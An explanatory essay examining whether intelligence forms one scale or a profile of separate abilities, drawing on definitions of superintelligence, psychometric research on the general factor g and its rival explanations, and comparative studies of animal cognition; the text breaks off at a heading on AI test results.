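# Whether Intelligence Is One Scale or Many Abilities, and What a Superintelligence Could Add

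## What it means to rank minds

On the single-scale view of intelligence, every mind has a place, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. Animals are low on the line, people are higher, and future machines are perhaps higher still. On a rival view, each mind has an ability profile, a list of its levels on many separate abilities such as memory, planning or navigation, and no single number can replace that list. Critics such as the technology writer Kevin Kelly argue that if no single line exists, the idea of superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human level, has no clear meaning.

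The idea that intelligence is a quantity is fairly recent. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) traces it to the Victorian statistician Francis Galton. On the older view there was little to rank. Writers before Galton mostly treated intelligence as a universal faculty that a being either has or lacks, and for most of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries people commonly believed that nature gave everyone much the same mental powers.

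Researchers have not agreed on what a ranking of minds should measure. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers six candidates: whatever IQ tests test, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency, and the ability to predict. These can rank the same minds differently, since a quick learner with little experience may solve fewer problems than a slow learner with a lot of it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges the lack of consensus but proposes a numerical measure meant to match how people already judge intelligence. People dismiss things with very little capacity, such as rocks and rivers, then look at how many different correct responses a system gives across situations, discounting any that only rephrase an earlier one. The resulting measure orders things sensibly from rocks to brains, but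 almost any measure would put a brain above a rock. Ranking two minds is harder when each is better than the other at something.

### Definitions of superintelligence

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known early definition of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965): one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (reprinted in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His definition treats each activity separately and contains no total score. Good compared the computers of his time with people in the same way. In a remark collected on the website organism.earth, he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation,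 and people the advantage in imagination.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, the one in general use, covers any mind that far outperforms people cognitively "in virtually all domains of interest". In *Letter from Utopia*, the interviewer Andy Fitch asked him what "cognitive" covers. Bostrom included the ability to understand what other people think and feel, but not any tendency to care about it. He also said that outperforming people at everything they do is a necessary but not sufficient description of superintelligence, since such a mind might know things that people have no inkling of. In his view, doing everything people do, only much faster, would be enough to reshape the world.

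A stricter version comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades performance within a single domain, meaning a class of problems:

- optimal, where doing better is impossible
- strongly superhuman, or better than all humans by a significant margin
- weakly superhuman, or better than all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time
- par-human, or about as good as most humans
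- subhuman, or worse than most humans

A superintelligence is then a mind that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The definition includes optimality because of cases like noughts and crosses, where a competent person can always force a draw and no mind can do better than play perfectly. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence still could not know everything or bring about every outcome that someone can describe.

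### Yudkowsky's scale

None of these definitions requires placing minds on a single line, but people who write about superintelligence often do so. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) ranks machines by what they would cost to build. Good observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, and concluded that the main difficulty lay in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and a further small percentage would buy "the baby Newton and better".

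The best-known version comes from Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences, which contrasts two diagrams. One shows the scale of everyday life, with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. The second puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that runs far to the right. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by minor genetic adjustments at most, while a far larger difference in brain design separates the village idiot from a chimpanzee. Bostrom took up the comparison and, according to Miles Brundage's review *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), thinks the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is likely to be smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

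The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap between people who had grown up on science fiction and people who had not. Readers discussing the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias explained it more usefully. One remarked that everybody can agree on the order of the points without anyone having defined the scale. Einstein might be 20 per cent smarter than the commenter, or three or ten times smarter, depending on the measure. Another noted that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the same reasoning would put the mouse right beside Einstein.

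In the same discussion, Anna Salamon distinguished two quantities the diagram could show, the design effort needed to build a mind and what the mind can accomplish. The gap in design effort between chimpanzees and humans is clearly much larger than any gap among humans, because the genetic differences took much longer to evolve. The comparison is less obvious for accomplishment, especially if one uses absolute differences instead of ratios. For example, neither a chimpanzee nor the village idiot would add much to technology, but Einstein might.

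Yudkowsky granted that these are different scales, though he doubted that they diverge as much as his critics supposed. He wanted to measure whatever in a mind produces accomplishments. If one of two identical Einsteins went into an asylum and the other was free to do physics, they would have different records despite having the same mind. That is a fair objection to counting achievements, but it doesn't give a unit for measuring minds. The diagram reasonably supports the idea that nothing in biology marks Einstein as the upper limit of what a mind can do. But the distances on it have no definite meaning until someone specifies what quantity they measure, and even the order looks secure partly because the examples are easy to rank.

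### Weights and dominance

A small example shows what a ranking needs. Suppose that tests measure two abilities and that three minds obtain the following scores.

| Mind | First ability | Second ability | Total with equal weights | Total with second ability counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 18 | 26 |

A beats B if the two abilities have equal weight, but B beats A if the second ability counts double. More generally, if the abilities have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, A's total is 9*w*₁ + 3*w*₂ and B's is 4*w*₁ + 7*w*₂. A's total is higher exactly when 5*w*₁ is greater than 4*w*₂. This means A ranks first only if the second ability counts for less than 1.25 times as much as the first, and the scores alone don't determine how much each ability should count.

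C ranks above both A and B for any positive weights, since it leads A by *w*₁ + 5*w*₂ and B by 6*w*₁ + *w*₂. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something, so C dominates A and B. Dominance is a partial order. It is consistent, since a mind that dominates C must also dominate A, but it leaves some pairs, such as A and B, unranked. One mind in a set can therefore rank above all the others even if some of the others can't be ranked against each other.

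The winner under equal weighting depends on the units of the tests, so equal weighting is not a neutral way to settle the A and B case. Suppose the makers of the second test report the square of each score. The order of the three minds on that test stays the same, but A's total becomes 18 and B's becomes 53, so B now wins with equal weights. Dominance is unaffected by any such change because it depends only on the order of the minds on each ability.

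Dominance is also weaker than superintelligence in one respect, because it doesn't require the large margin that Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all do. C leads A by only one point on the first ability, and nobody would call that far superior. Measuring a margin requires a yardstick within each domain, such as the share of games won or the time needed to finish a job, but it doesn't require weighing one domain against another. Yudkowsky's definition amounts to dominance with a large margin wherever one is possible.

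Bostrom's "virtually all" is looser because it allows exceptions, so the ranking can again depend on how abilities are weighted. If a machine leads people by 10 points on 99 abilities and trails them by 5 points on one, people rank higher overall only if that one ability carries more than 198 times the weight of each of the others. Someone could insist on such weights, but would have to explain why that ability matters so much.

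### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places AI researchers on a spectrum between two positions. Intelligence realists hold that intelligence is one universal computational process in all systems, that science can discover this process, and that one can rank systems by how well they approximate it. Intelligence pluralists hold that intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only within the environment and history that shaped it, and that comparing the "intelligence" of different systems is impossible or meaningless. A realist will say that X is more intelligent than Y, someone in between will say that X is more intelligent at a certain task, and a full pluralist will call the comparison a category error.

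Realists need to say what the common process is and why closeness to it fixes the weights that the example left open. Showing that some systems do well at many tasks is not enough. Even then, as Oldenburg and colleagues say, a full ranking does not follow, because there may be a best way of turning computing resources into performance while different systems are optimal under different limits on those resources. A and B might each be the best possible mind for its own limits on time and memory. In the study of people, realists appeal to the general factor, the one statistical dimension that accounts for most of what a set of test scores share, and pluralists reply that it may be only a convenient summary.

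The case pluralists must make depends on how much they deny. Oldenburg and colleagues discuss desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of the distances and directions they have travelled. This method suits a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. Realists answer that ants and people use different methods to solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that human analysts impose the category "path planning" afterwards, and that different animals in different surroundings face different problems.

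The rejoinder matters for the example above because the table depends on all three minds being able to take the same two tests. A pluralist who denies only that the two columns can be weighed against each other must still rank C first. To reject that ranking too, the pluralist has to deny that the minds can be compared even within a single column. This is somewhat plausible for octopuses, which do much of their neural processing in their arms and whose lives contain little that resembles a human test. It is much less plausible for a machine working on a task that people set and whose result they can check, such as a game of chess, which has a winner whatever sort of mind is playing.

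Oldenburg and colleagues point out that the stronger denial also has a problem. If every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to study relational properties, such as the danger one agent poses to others. A pluralist can therefore give up ranking minds by intelligence and still conclude that a particular machine threatens people.

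Many researchers hold a view between these two. A researcher may believe in a universal process but still test each domain separately because no workable universal test exists yet. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject a linear model of intelligence but keep the term "general intelligence", which they use to mean the ability to achieve a broad range of goals, not a unified capacity. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Such a system would compare to people as A does to B.

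### Three separate questions

Arguments about the single scale tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether abilities rise together is an empirical question. If levels on ten abilities varied independently and without ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds dominated the other, by being higher on all ten, would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Nearly every comparison would then depend on how the abilities were weighted. If the abilities were strongly correlated, dominance would be common and the weights would seldom matter. A correlation among people need not hold between species, or between people and machines.

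Correlations between abilities cannot establish whether any overall measure of intelligence is non-arbitrary. Even if abilities rose together in every mind tested so far, there might be no principled way to rank the few pairs in which each mind is better at different things. A principled set of weights could also exist even if abilities were unrelated. Some theorists have tried to derive one by defining intelligence as success across all possible environments.

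The example shows that a mind could logically far exceed ours without a single scale of intelligence, since C needs neither correlated abilities nor agreed weights. Whether anyone could build such a mind is a separate question. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, uses "intelligence" to mean being better at many mental tasks because of many good mental modules, so that "there's no one place to improve it". He infers that no single project could increase its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world. This conclusion concerns how fast improvement would happen and who would control it, so it still allows for many projects improving one module after another until some machine has a profile like C's.

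## Evidence for a general ability in people and other animals

Someone who does well on almost any test of mental ability will probably do well on the others, as Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out. Psychologists have tested vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits, reasoning about abstract figures and many other abilities, and scores on different tests almost always correlate positively, a pattern they call the positive manifold. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern, but psychologists still disagree about its cause, and the evidence from other animals is much more limited.

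### From test scores to a general factor

The calculation starts from a table of scores, with a row for each person and a column for each test. Since tests use different units, the researcher first converts each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that test's average (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average). To correlate two tests, the researcher multiplies each person's two converted scores and averages the products over everyone. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive if the same people tend to be above average on both tests. A correlation matrix lists the correlation for every pair of tests. Suppose that three tests all correlate at 0.5.

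| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Test 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A component is a weighted sum of the converted scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component uses the weights that spread people out as much as possible. Here every pair of tests has the same correlation, 0.5, so each test gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum, which measures the spread, is then a third of the total of all nine entries in the matrix, or (3 + 6 × 0.5)/3 = 2. This is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Multiplying the matrix by the column (1, 1, 1) gives (2, 2, 2), which is twice the original column. The other two eigenvalues are 0.5 each. Each converted test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3 and the first component accounts for 67 per cent of it.

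The baseline for that figure is 33 per cent, because three uncorrelated tests would have three eigenvalues of 1 and any component would hold a third of the variance. In general, if *n* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component holds (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variance. With eleven tests correlating at 0.5, the share is 55 per cent, and it falls towards 50 per cent as more tests are added.

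Factor analysis, a related method, treats each test score as the sum of a common factor and something specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the factor. In the example, every loading must be √0.5, or about 0.71, because any two must multiply to 0.5. The factor accounts for half of the variance in each test, less than the component's 67 per cent, because a component also includes some of the specific variance.

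A general factor will appear whenever all the correlations between tests are positive. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in his essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that this follows from algebra alone. He generated random matrices of positive correlations for five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average. Finding a general factor therefore adds little to the finding that the tests correlate positively. Kovacs and Conway call it an "illusion of explanation" to treat the factor as the reason for the correlations.

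### Results in people

The English psychologist Charles Spearman began this line of research in *General Intelligence* (1904) with small groups of schoolchildren. His best-known table comes from 22 boys at a preparatory school who were all taking music lessons. It compares their class ranks in four school subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell two pitches apart.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
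|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The correlations in the table average 0.61, and the first component accounts for about 68 per cent of the variance. Spearman was more impressed that the figures shrink almost without exception from left to right and from top to bottom. A single common factor would produce this order. If each correlation is the product of the two subjects' loadings on that factor, then the Classics–English correlation times the French–Music correlation should equal Classics–Music times French–English. In the table, the two products are 0.44 and 0.42.

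Among 24 children at a village school, Spearman found that the ability to discriminate sounds, lights and weights correlated with ratings of intelligence at only 0.38 on average. He then applied a formula meant to remove errors of measurement, which raised the figure to 1.01, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. After further checks he settled on 1.00 and concluded that the element common to the senses was the same as the element common to the intelligences. He proposed that dissimilar branches of intellectual activity correlate only because they share one "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", but added that this law needed far broader evidence before anyone could accept it.

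Larger and more varied sets of tests also showed positive correlations, but, as Shalizi recounts, one factor could not account for them. For example, vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with the ability to rotate shapes in the mind. Researchers therefore added group factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, between the tests and the general factor. The psychologist John Carroll gave this hierarchy its standard form in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), after reanalysing more than 460 data sets. He put narrow abilities at the bottom and broad ones in the middle, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (using what one has learned). He put the general factor, or *g*, at the top because the broad abilities also correlate with one another.

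Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which applies the same methods to AI systems, reports that the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's test scores. Shalizi puts the share between a quarter and two-thirds, and typically at about a third. Part of the gap probably reflects the difference between components and factors. The choice of tests seems to matter less, since different batteries yield general factors that correlate above 0.95, according to Krakauer. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because psychologists often accept a new intelligence test on the grounds that it correlates with the old ones, so a test of a separate ability might never get into a battery.

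Correlations of this size make it much easier to rank people, but they fall far short of putting everyone in one order. If ten abilities all correlated at 0.5 and followed the usual bell curve, one of two randomly chosen people would be higher on all ten in 2 cases out of 11, compared with 1 in 512 if the abilities were unrelated. In the other 9 cases out of 11, the ranking would depend on the weight given to each ability.

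The correlations are also weaker among people with high scores. Kovacs and Conway conclude that ability is fairly general below the average IQ and quite specific at the top, where a profile of strengths and weaknesses is more informative than a total. This is a problem for extending the human scale upwards, because a single number describes people best at the low end.

### Thomson's sampling model

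Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the regularity. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued from 1916 onwards that the regularity could exist without any such capacity.

Suppose that a mind contains 1,000 small abilities, equally important and independent, so that skill at one does not predict skill at any other. Each test draws on a separately chosen random half of them, and the score is their sum. Any two tests will share about 250 of the 500 abilities that each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. Three such tests give the matrix in the worked example, and their first component accounts for 67 per cent of the variance. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives the general rule that if two tests draw on fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the abilities, their expected correlation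 is √(*p*₁*p*₂).

With only three tests, about 125 of the abilities would contribute to all of them, and someone might call those 125 the general ability. With eleven tests, each ability would have a (1/2)¹¹, or 1 in 2,048, chance of contributing to every one. Probably no ability would contribute to all eleven, yet the first component would still account for about 55 per cent of the variance.

Shalizi simulated a less tidy version of the model. He gave each of 11 tests a random number of abilities from a common pool and a random number of its own, then generated scores for 1,000 people. The tests drew on 2,766 independent abilities in all, yet one factor described 48 per cent of the variance in scores. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times, the average was 29 per cent. The simulated scores also passed a standard check for whether one factor is enough. Scores from real intelligence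 tests fail that check, so this simple form of the model produces scores that one factor describes too well.

Tredoux objects that Thomson assumed the general ability he was trying to explain away. Each small ability can contribute to any test, so in Tredoux's view the pool is general intelligence divided into parts, and the fraction of the pool that a test uses is equivalent to its loading on *g*. The arithmetic partly supports him. In the example with 1,000 abilities, a person's total over the whole pool correlates with each test at √0.5, the same as the loading that factor analysis finds, so people with a higher total do tend to do better on every test.

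But the total is a sum of a thousand unrelated small abilities. Two people with the same total could be good at quite different ones, and nothing in either brain would correspond to the total except the whole collection. In Thomson's model, people therefore have a rough overall rank, but no single capacity determines it. The rank may be enough to show that minds can be ranked, but the lack of a single capacity matters to anyone who hopes to find one and increase it.

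The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck also raised empirical objections to the model. They argued that some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although they should draw on few abilities, and that some apparently unrelated tests correlate more strongly than similar ones. They added that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, although the model implies that they should be general. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues doubt that the facts behind these criticisms are robust (*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, 2017).

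### Mutualism

In Thomson's model the small abilities never affect one another. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that abilities begin unrelated and come to correlate because they help each other grow. For instance, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn use short-term memory more efficiently. The researchers compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with clean water also tended to have more fish and more kinds of plants, a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality, but an ecologist would explain the pattern by the effects of water, fish and plants on one another.

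The model borrows an equation from population biology. Each ability *x*ᵢ grows at a rate *a*ᵢ towards a limit *K*ᵢ, which depends on the person's genes and environment, and the other abilities add to its growth:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

*M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* boosts ability *i*, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. An adult's level on each ability is therefore that ability's own limit plus a contribution from every other ability.

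If two abilities help each other with strength *m*, and their independent limits vary equally between people, their final levels correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²). A correlation of 0.5 requires *m* to be about 0.27. Much weaker links are enough when there are more abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities, independent limits and every link set at 0.05, and the final levels correlated at close to 0.5. One factor fitted the results well, although the model contained no general ability. The pattern was much the same when some links were zero or slightly negative. When links were stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the simulation also produced group factors like those in Carroll's hierarchy.

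People in the simulation still differ in their overall level, because some happen to have higher limits on average. One person might score well because of an exceptional memory that has helped their other abilities, and another because of an exceptional command of language.

### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea that tests draw on overlapping processes, but add that the ones that overlap most are the executive processes, which keep a person's attention on the task and protect information from distraction. Almost every test requires executive processes, whereas verbal or spatial processes matter mainly for verbal or spatial tests. Kovacs and Conway do not regard the executive processes as one central faculty, and no single process is required for every test.

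In Thomson's model, small abilities add together, so a surplus of one can make up for a lack of another. In process overlap theory, executive processes such as attention are a bottleneck, so other skills can't make up for their failure. Someone whose attention fails on half the questions in a vocabulary or spatial test can answer at most about half of them correctly, however good their vocabulary or spatial imagination. Someone whose attention rarely fails will have scores that depend mostly on those specific skills. Correlations between tests should therefore be strongest among people with low scores and weakest among people with high scores, which is what researchers find.

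The theory also explains why some memory tests predict intelligence better than others. Repeating a list of words predicts intelligence less well than reading a series of sentences while remembering the last word of each. The second task requires the same storage but also places more demand on attention. Similarly, repeating digits backwards correlates more strongly with *g* than repeating them in order.

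### Telling the explanations apart

Analysing more test scores in the usual way is unlikely to settle the matter, so other kinds of evidence are needed. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) shows that a modern version of Thomson's model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two models give radically different accounts of how the brain works. Some versions of mutualism also imply exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model.

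If *g* is one thing, researchers should be able to find it in the brain. They have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency or plasticity of neurons, and there is good evidence that all of these matter. But van der Maas and colleagues note that none is generally accepted as the single cause. Brain size, for example, correlates with intelligence at only about 0.4 among adults, according to Tredoux. Researchers have failed to agree on a candidate for a century, which counts against a single cause, but not decisively, because the right measurement may not exist yet.

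A more direct test is to train one ability and measure the others. If a single cause explains the correlations, practicing one skill should leave unrelated skills unchanged, whereas under mutualism the gain should spread. Studies mostly find that transfer is weak and confined to related abilities. This seems to count against mutualism, but a short training study could easily miss the small effect it predicts. In the simulation with 16 abilities, raising the limit of one ability would eventually raise each of the others by only a sixth as much.

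Mutualism also implies that a person who is ahead in one ability should later gain more in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) reports this pattern in people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a *g* model.

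In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) dispute this sort of evidence. They had already argued that the 2017 result might be a statistical artefact. In the new paper, they examined a similar claim about 160 Chinese schoolchildren by simulating data with the same correlations and fitting five models. Associative learning and fluid intelligence appeared to reinforce each other in only one model. They appeared to have the opposite effect in two models run backwards in time and no effect in another, and the last model fitted well without any direct influence between them. The evidence from tracking people over time is therefore inconclusive, and an experiment that changed one ability would be more convincing.

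Process overlap theory has done better with its predictions so far. Kovacs and Conway predicted that correlations between tests of working memory would weaken as ability rises, and would weaken more than correlations between tests of simple short-term memory. Their own study with a colleague supported both predictions. A single cause with the same influence at every level would not produce this result, though a proponent of *g* could argue that its influence fades among the most able. Proponents of process overlap theory also admit that it defines the executive processes rather vaguely. More than one explanation may be correct, and van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2017 that *g*, sampling and mutualism could all play a part.

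### Thurstone and Gardner

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, rejected a single general ability in 1938 after giving 240 students a large battery of tests. He proposed seven primary mental abilities, which *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* lists as verbal comprehension, verbal fluency, numerical ability, perceptual speed, inductive reasoning, memory and spatial visualisation. His argument rested partly on the mathematical fact that many different sets of factors can explain the same correlations between test scores. Thurstone chose the set in which each test depended on as few factors as possible, and no general factor appeared in it.

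The students Thurstone tested were unusually able, however, and correlations are weaker in such groups. He later found that the primary abilities correlated, and he accepted that one could extract a general factor from them. Carroll's hierarchy combines Thurstone's abilities with Spearman's general factor. It also makes their dispute look smaller, because much of it was about which of several accurate summaries to prefer.

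The psychologist Howard Gardner made the more radical claim in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that there are seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising kinds of plants and animals. He drew up his list by looking for abilities that brain damage can destroy or spare separately, that appear in isolation in prodigies and savants, and that have their own course of development. He did not derive it from test scores.

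Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences in *Beyond g* (2006) by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. If the intelligences were independent, scores on tests of different intelligences should have been nearly uncorrelated. Instead, the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests all had substantial loadings on a general factor. Bodily skill was largely separate, as were some of the musical and intrapersonal measures. Gardner has complained that such tests measure most abilities through language and logic, which would make the scores correlate. That could be true of some tests, but his supporters have not produced fairer tests on which the correlations vanish. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* describes his theory as disputed because it lacks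 substantial evidence, and hierarchical theories as the most widely accepted.

Gardner's evidence from brain damage shows that some abilities depend at least partly on different machinery, which test scores cannot establish. A stroke, for example, can take away a person's speech and leave their spatial sense intact. Shalizi makes the same point with studies of brain injuries, which have uncovered many specific connections between abilities that factor analysis never predicted. But abilities that depend on different machinery can still be correlated, just as the heart and lungs are different organs but both tend to work better in someone who is fit.

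### Differences within a species and between species

The evidence so far concerns differences between people, but researchers have used the same methods to study differences between animals of the same species. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance. It would have accounted for 20 per cent if the tasks had been unrelated. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a general structure in pigeons. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs, but cautions that it is so far only a statistical construct and needs validation before anyone calls it general intelligence.

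The correlations are generally weaker in animals than in people. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations from animal studies and found an average of about 0.19. By the formula above, the first component of ten tasks with that average correlation would account for about 27 per cent of the variance, compared with 10 per cent if the tasks were unrelated. Animals are hard to test reliably, and unreliable tests lower correlations, so the true figure may be higher.

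Even a strong general factor within every species would be little evidence about how species differ from one another. Suppose that in each of two bird species, individuals with good memory for places also have good memory for colours, perhaps because healthy brains do better at both. Suppose also that one species lives by hiding food and recovering it months later, so evolution has improved its memory for places but not for colours. The two abilities would be correlated within each species, but the food-hiding species would outperform the other only at remembering places. Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of pine seeds every autumn, fits this description. In a 1995 comparison of four species in the crow family, nutcrackers excelled at remembering locations but showed no similar advantage with colours.

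A general factor also reflects only what varies in the group tested. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can use language, so the ability to use it explains almost none of the differences in their scores. It could still be one of the main differences between people and chimpanzees. The general factor found among people therefore may not describe how people differ from chimpanzees.

A similar mismatch appears as individual children develop. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that followed children and found that *g* was strong at each age but only very weakly related to how each child developed. In one of the studies, the children who made broad gains one year were not the ones who made them the next. If differences between children don't determine how a single child changes, they are an even less reliable guide to what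 evolution changed between species.

### The ladder of nature

In their 1969 paper *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked the practice of ranking animals. The *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, is the ancient idea that living things form a single series from lowest to highest. Hodos and Campbell complained that psychologists still compared fish, reptiles, birds, rats, cats and monkeys as if these were successive stages on the way to human beings. Evolution is a branching tree. Monkeys didn't descend from cats, or cats from rats, and each has been evolving separately since their last common ancestor. A difference between a rat and a monkey therefore doesn't show what evolution added at a later stage.

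This objection is decisive against reading the ladder as history. It is weaker against a ranking by performance, since one can rank runners by speed without supposing that the slow ones are ancestors of the fast ones. Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to the chimpanzee to Einstein could still be right as a claim about what each can do, but it does not describe a path that evolution took and that machines will continue along.

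In 2006, Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson tried to rank nonhuman primates by performance. They combined published experiments of nine kinds, including detour problems, tool use, delayed memory tasks and learning to reverse an earlier choice, because a single experiment can mislead if one species sees the apparatus better, handles it more easily or wants the food more. Some genera did consistently better than others across the different kinds of task, with the great apes at the top, and there was little sign that particular genera excelled at particular tasks. In a 2007 follow-up, the ranking matched absolute brain size better than brain size relative to the body.

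A rough single scale worked fairly well in this comparison of primate species. But primates are close relatives with similar eyes and hands, and all nine kinds of task came from human laboratories. We can't use the result to place an octopus or a nutcracker on the same scale.

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and cause and effect, but the children were far better at learning from others and tracking what others were paying attention to. This suggests that human abilities do not all surpass those of apes at the same age or by the same amount. The study does not show that apes equal people in physical reasoning, because older children would have done better at everything.

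Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence on differences within and between species in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) and concluded that general intelligence is probably not unique to humans. They found good support within rodent species and in comparisons between primate species, but more mixed results among individual primates. In one of the critical replies in the same journal, David Shuker and colleagues argued that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, and that a pattern of scores therefore cannot show how minds work or evolved. Thomson's model supports this criticism, since thousands of specialised abilities could produce the same pattern. A ranking such as Deaner's can still predict which primates will do well at another laboratory task, whatever produces the ranking.

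### The chimpanzee Ayumu

If people outperform chimpanzees at every cognitive task, then people rank higher however the tasks are weighted. An experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported in 2007 seemed to provide an exception. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu had learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the critical test, five numerals appeared at scattered positions for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals.

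When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80 per cent of the trials right. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to move the eyes around the screen, the students' score fell to about 40 per cent while Ayumu's stayed at about 80. Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested that young chimpanzees have something like a photographic memory, and that human ancestors may have lost it while acquiring other abilities such as language.

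But Ayumu had practised for a long time, and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extended practice at the same task, and their accuracy at 210 milliseconds rose to Ayumu's level. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students, and both exceeded his level. These samples are very small, but they are enough to show that people can perform this well. Ayumu was also the best of the chimpanzees in the original study, so a fair comparison would be with the best people, not average ones.

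Equal practice is hard to define here because the students had been reading numerals since childhood, while Ayumu had used them only in the laboratory. If both had started with unfamiliar symbols, he might have learned the memory task more quickly than the students. Nobody has shown this, so the experiment is poor evidence that chimpanzees surpass people at any kind of memory.

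## Whether AI test results reduce to one number

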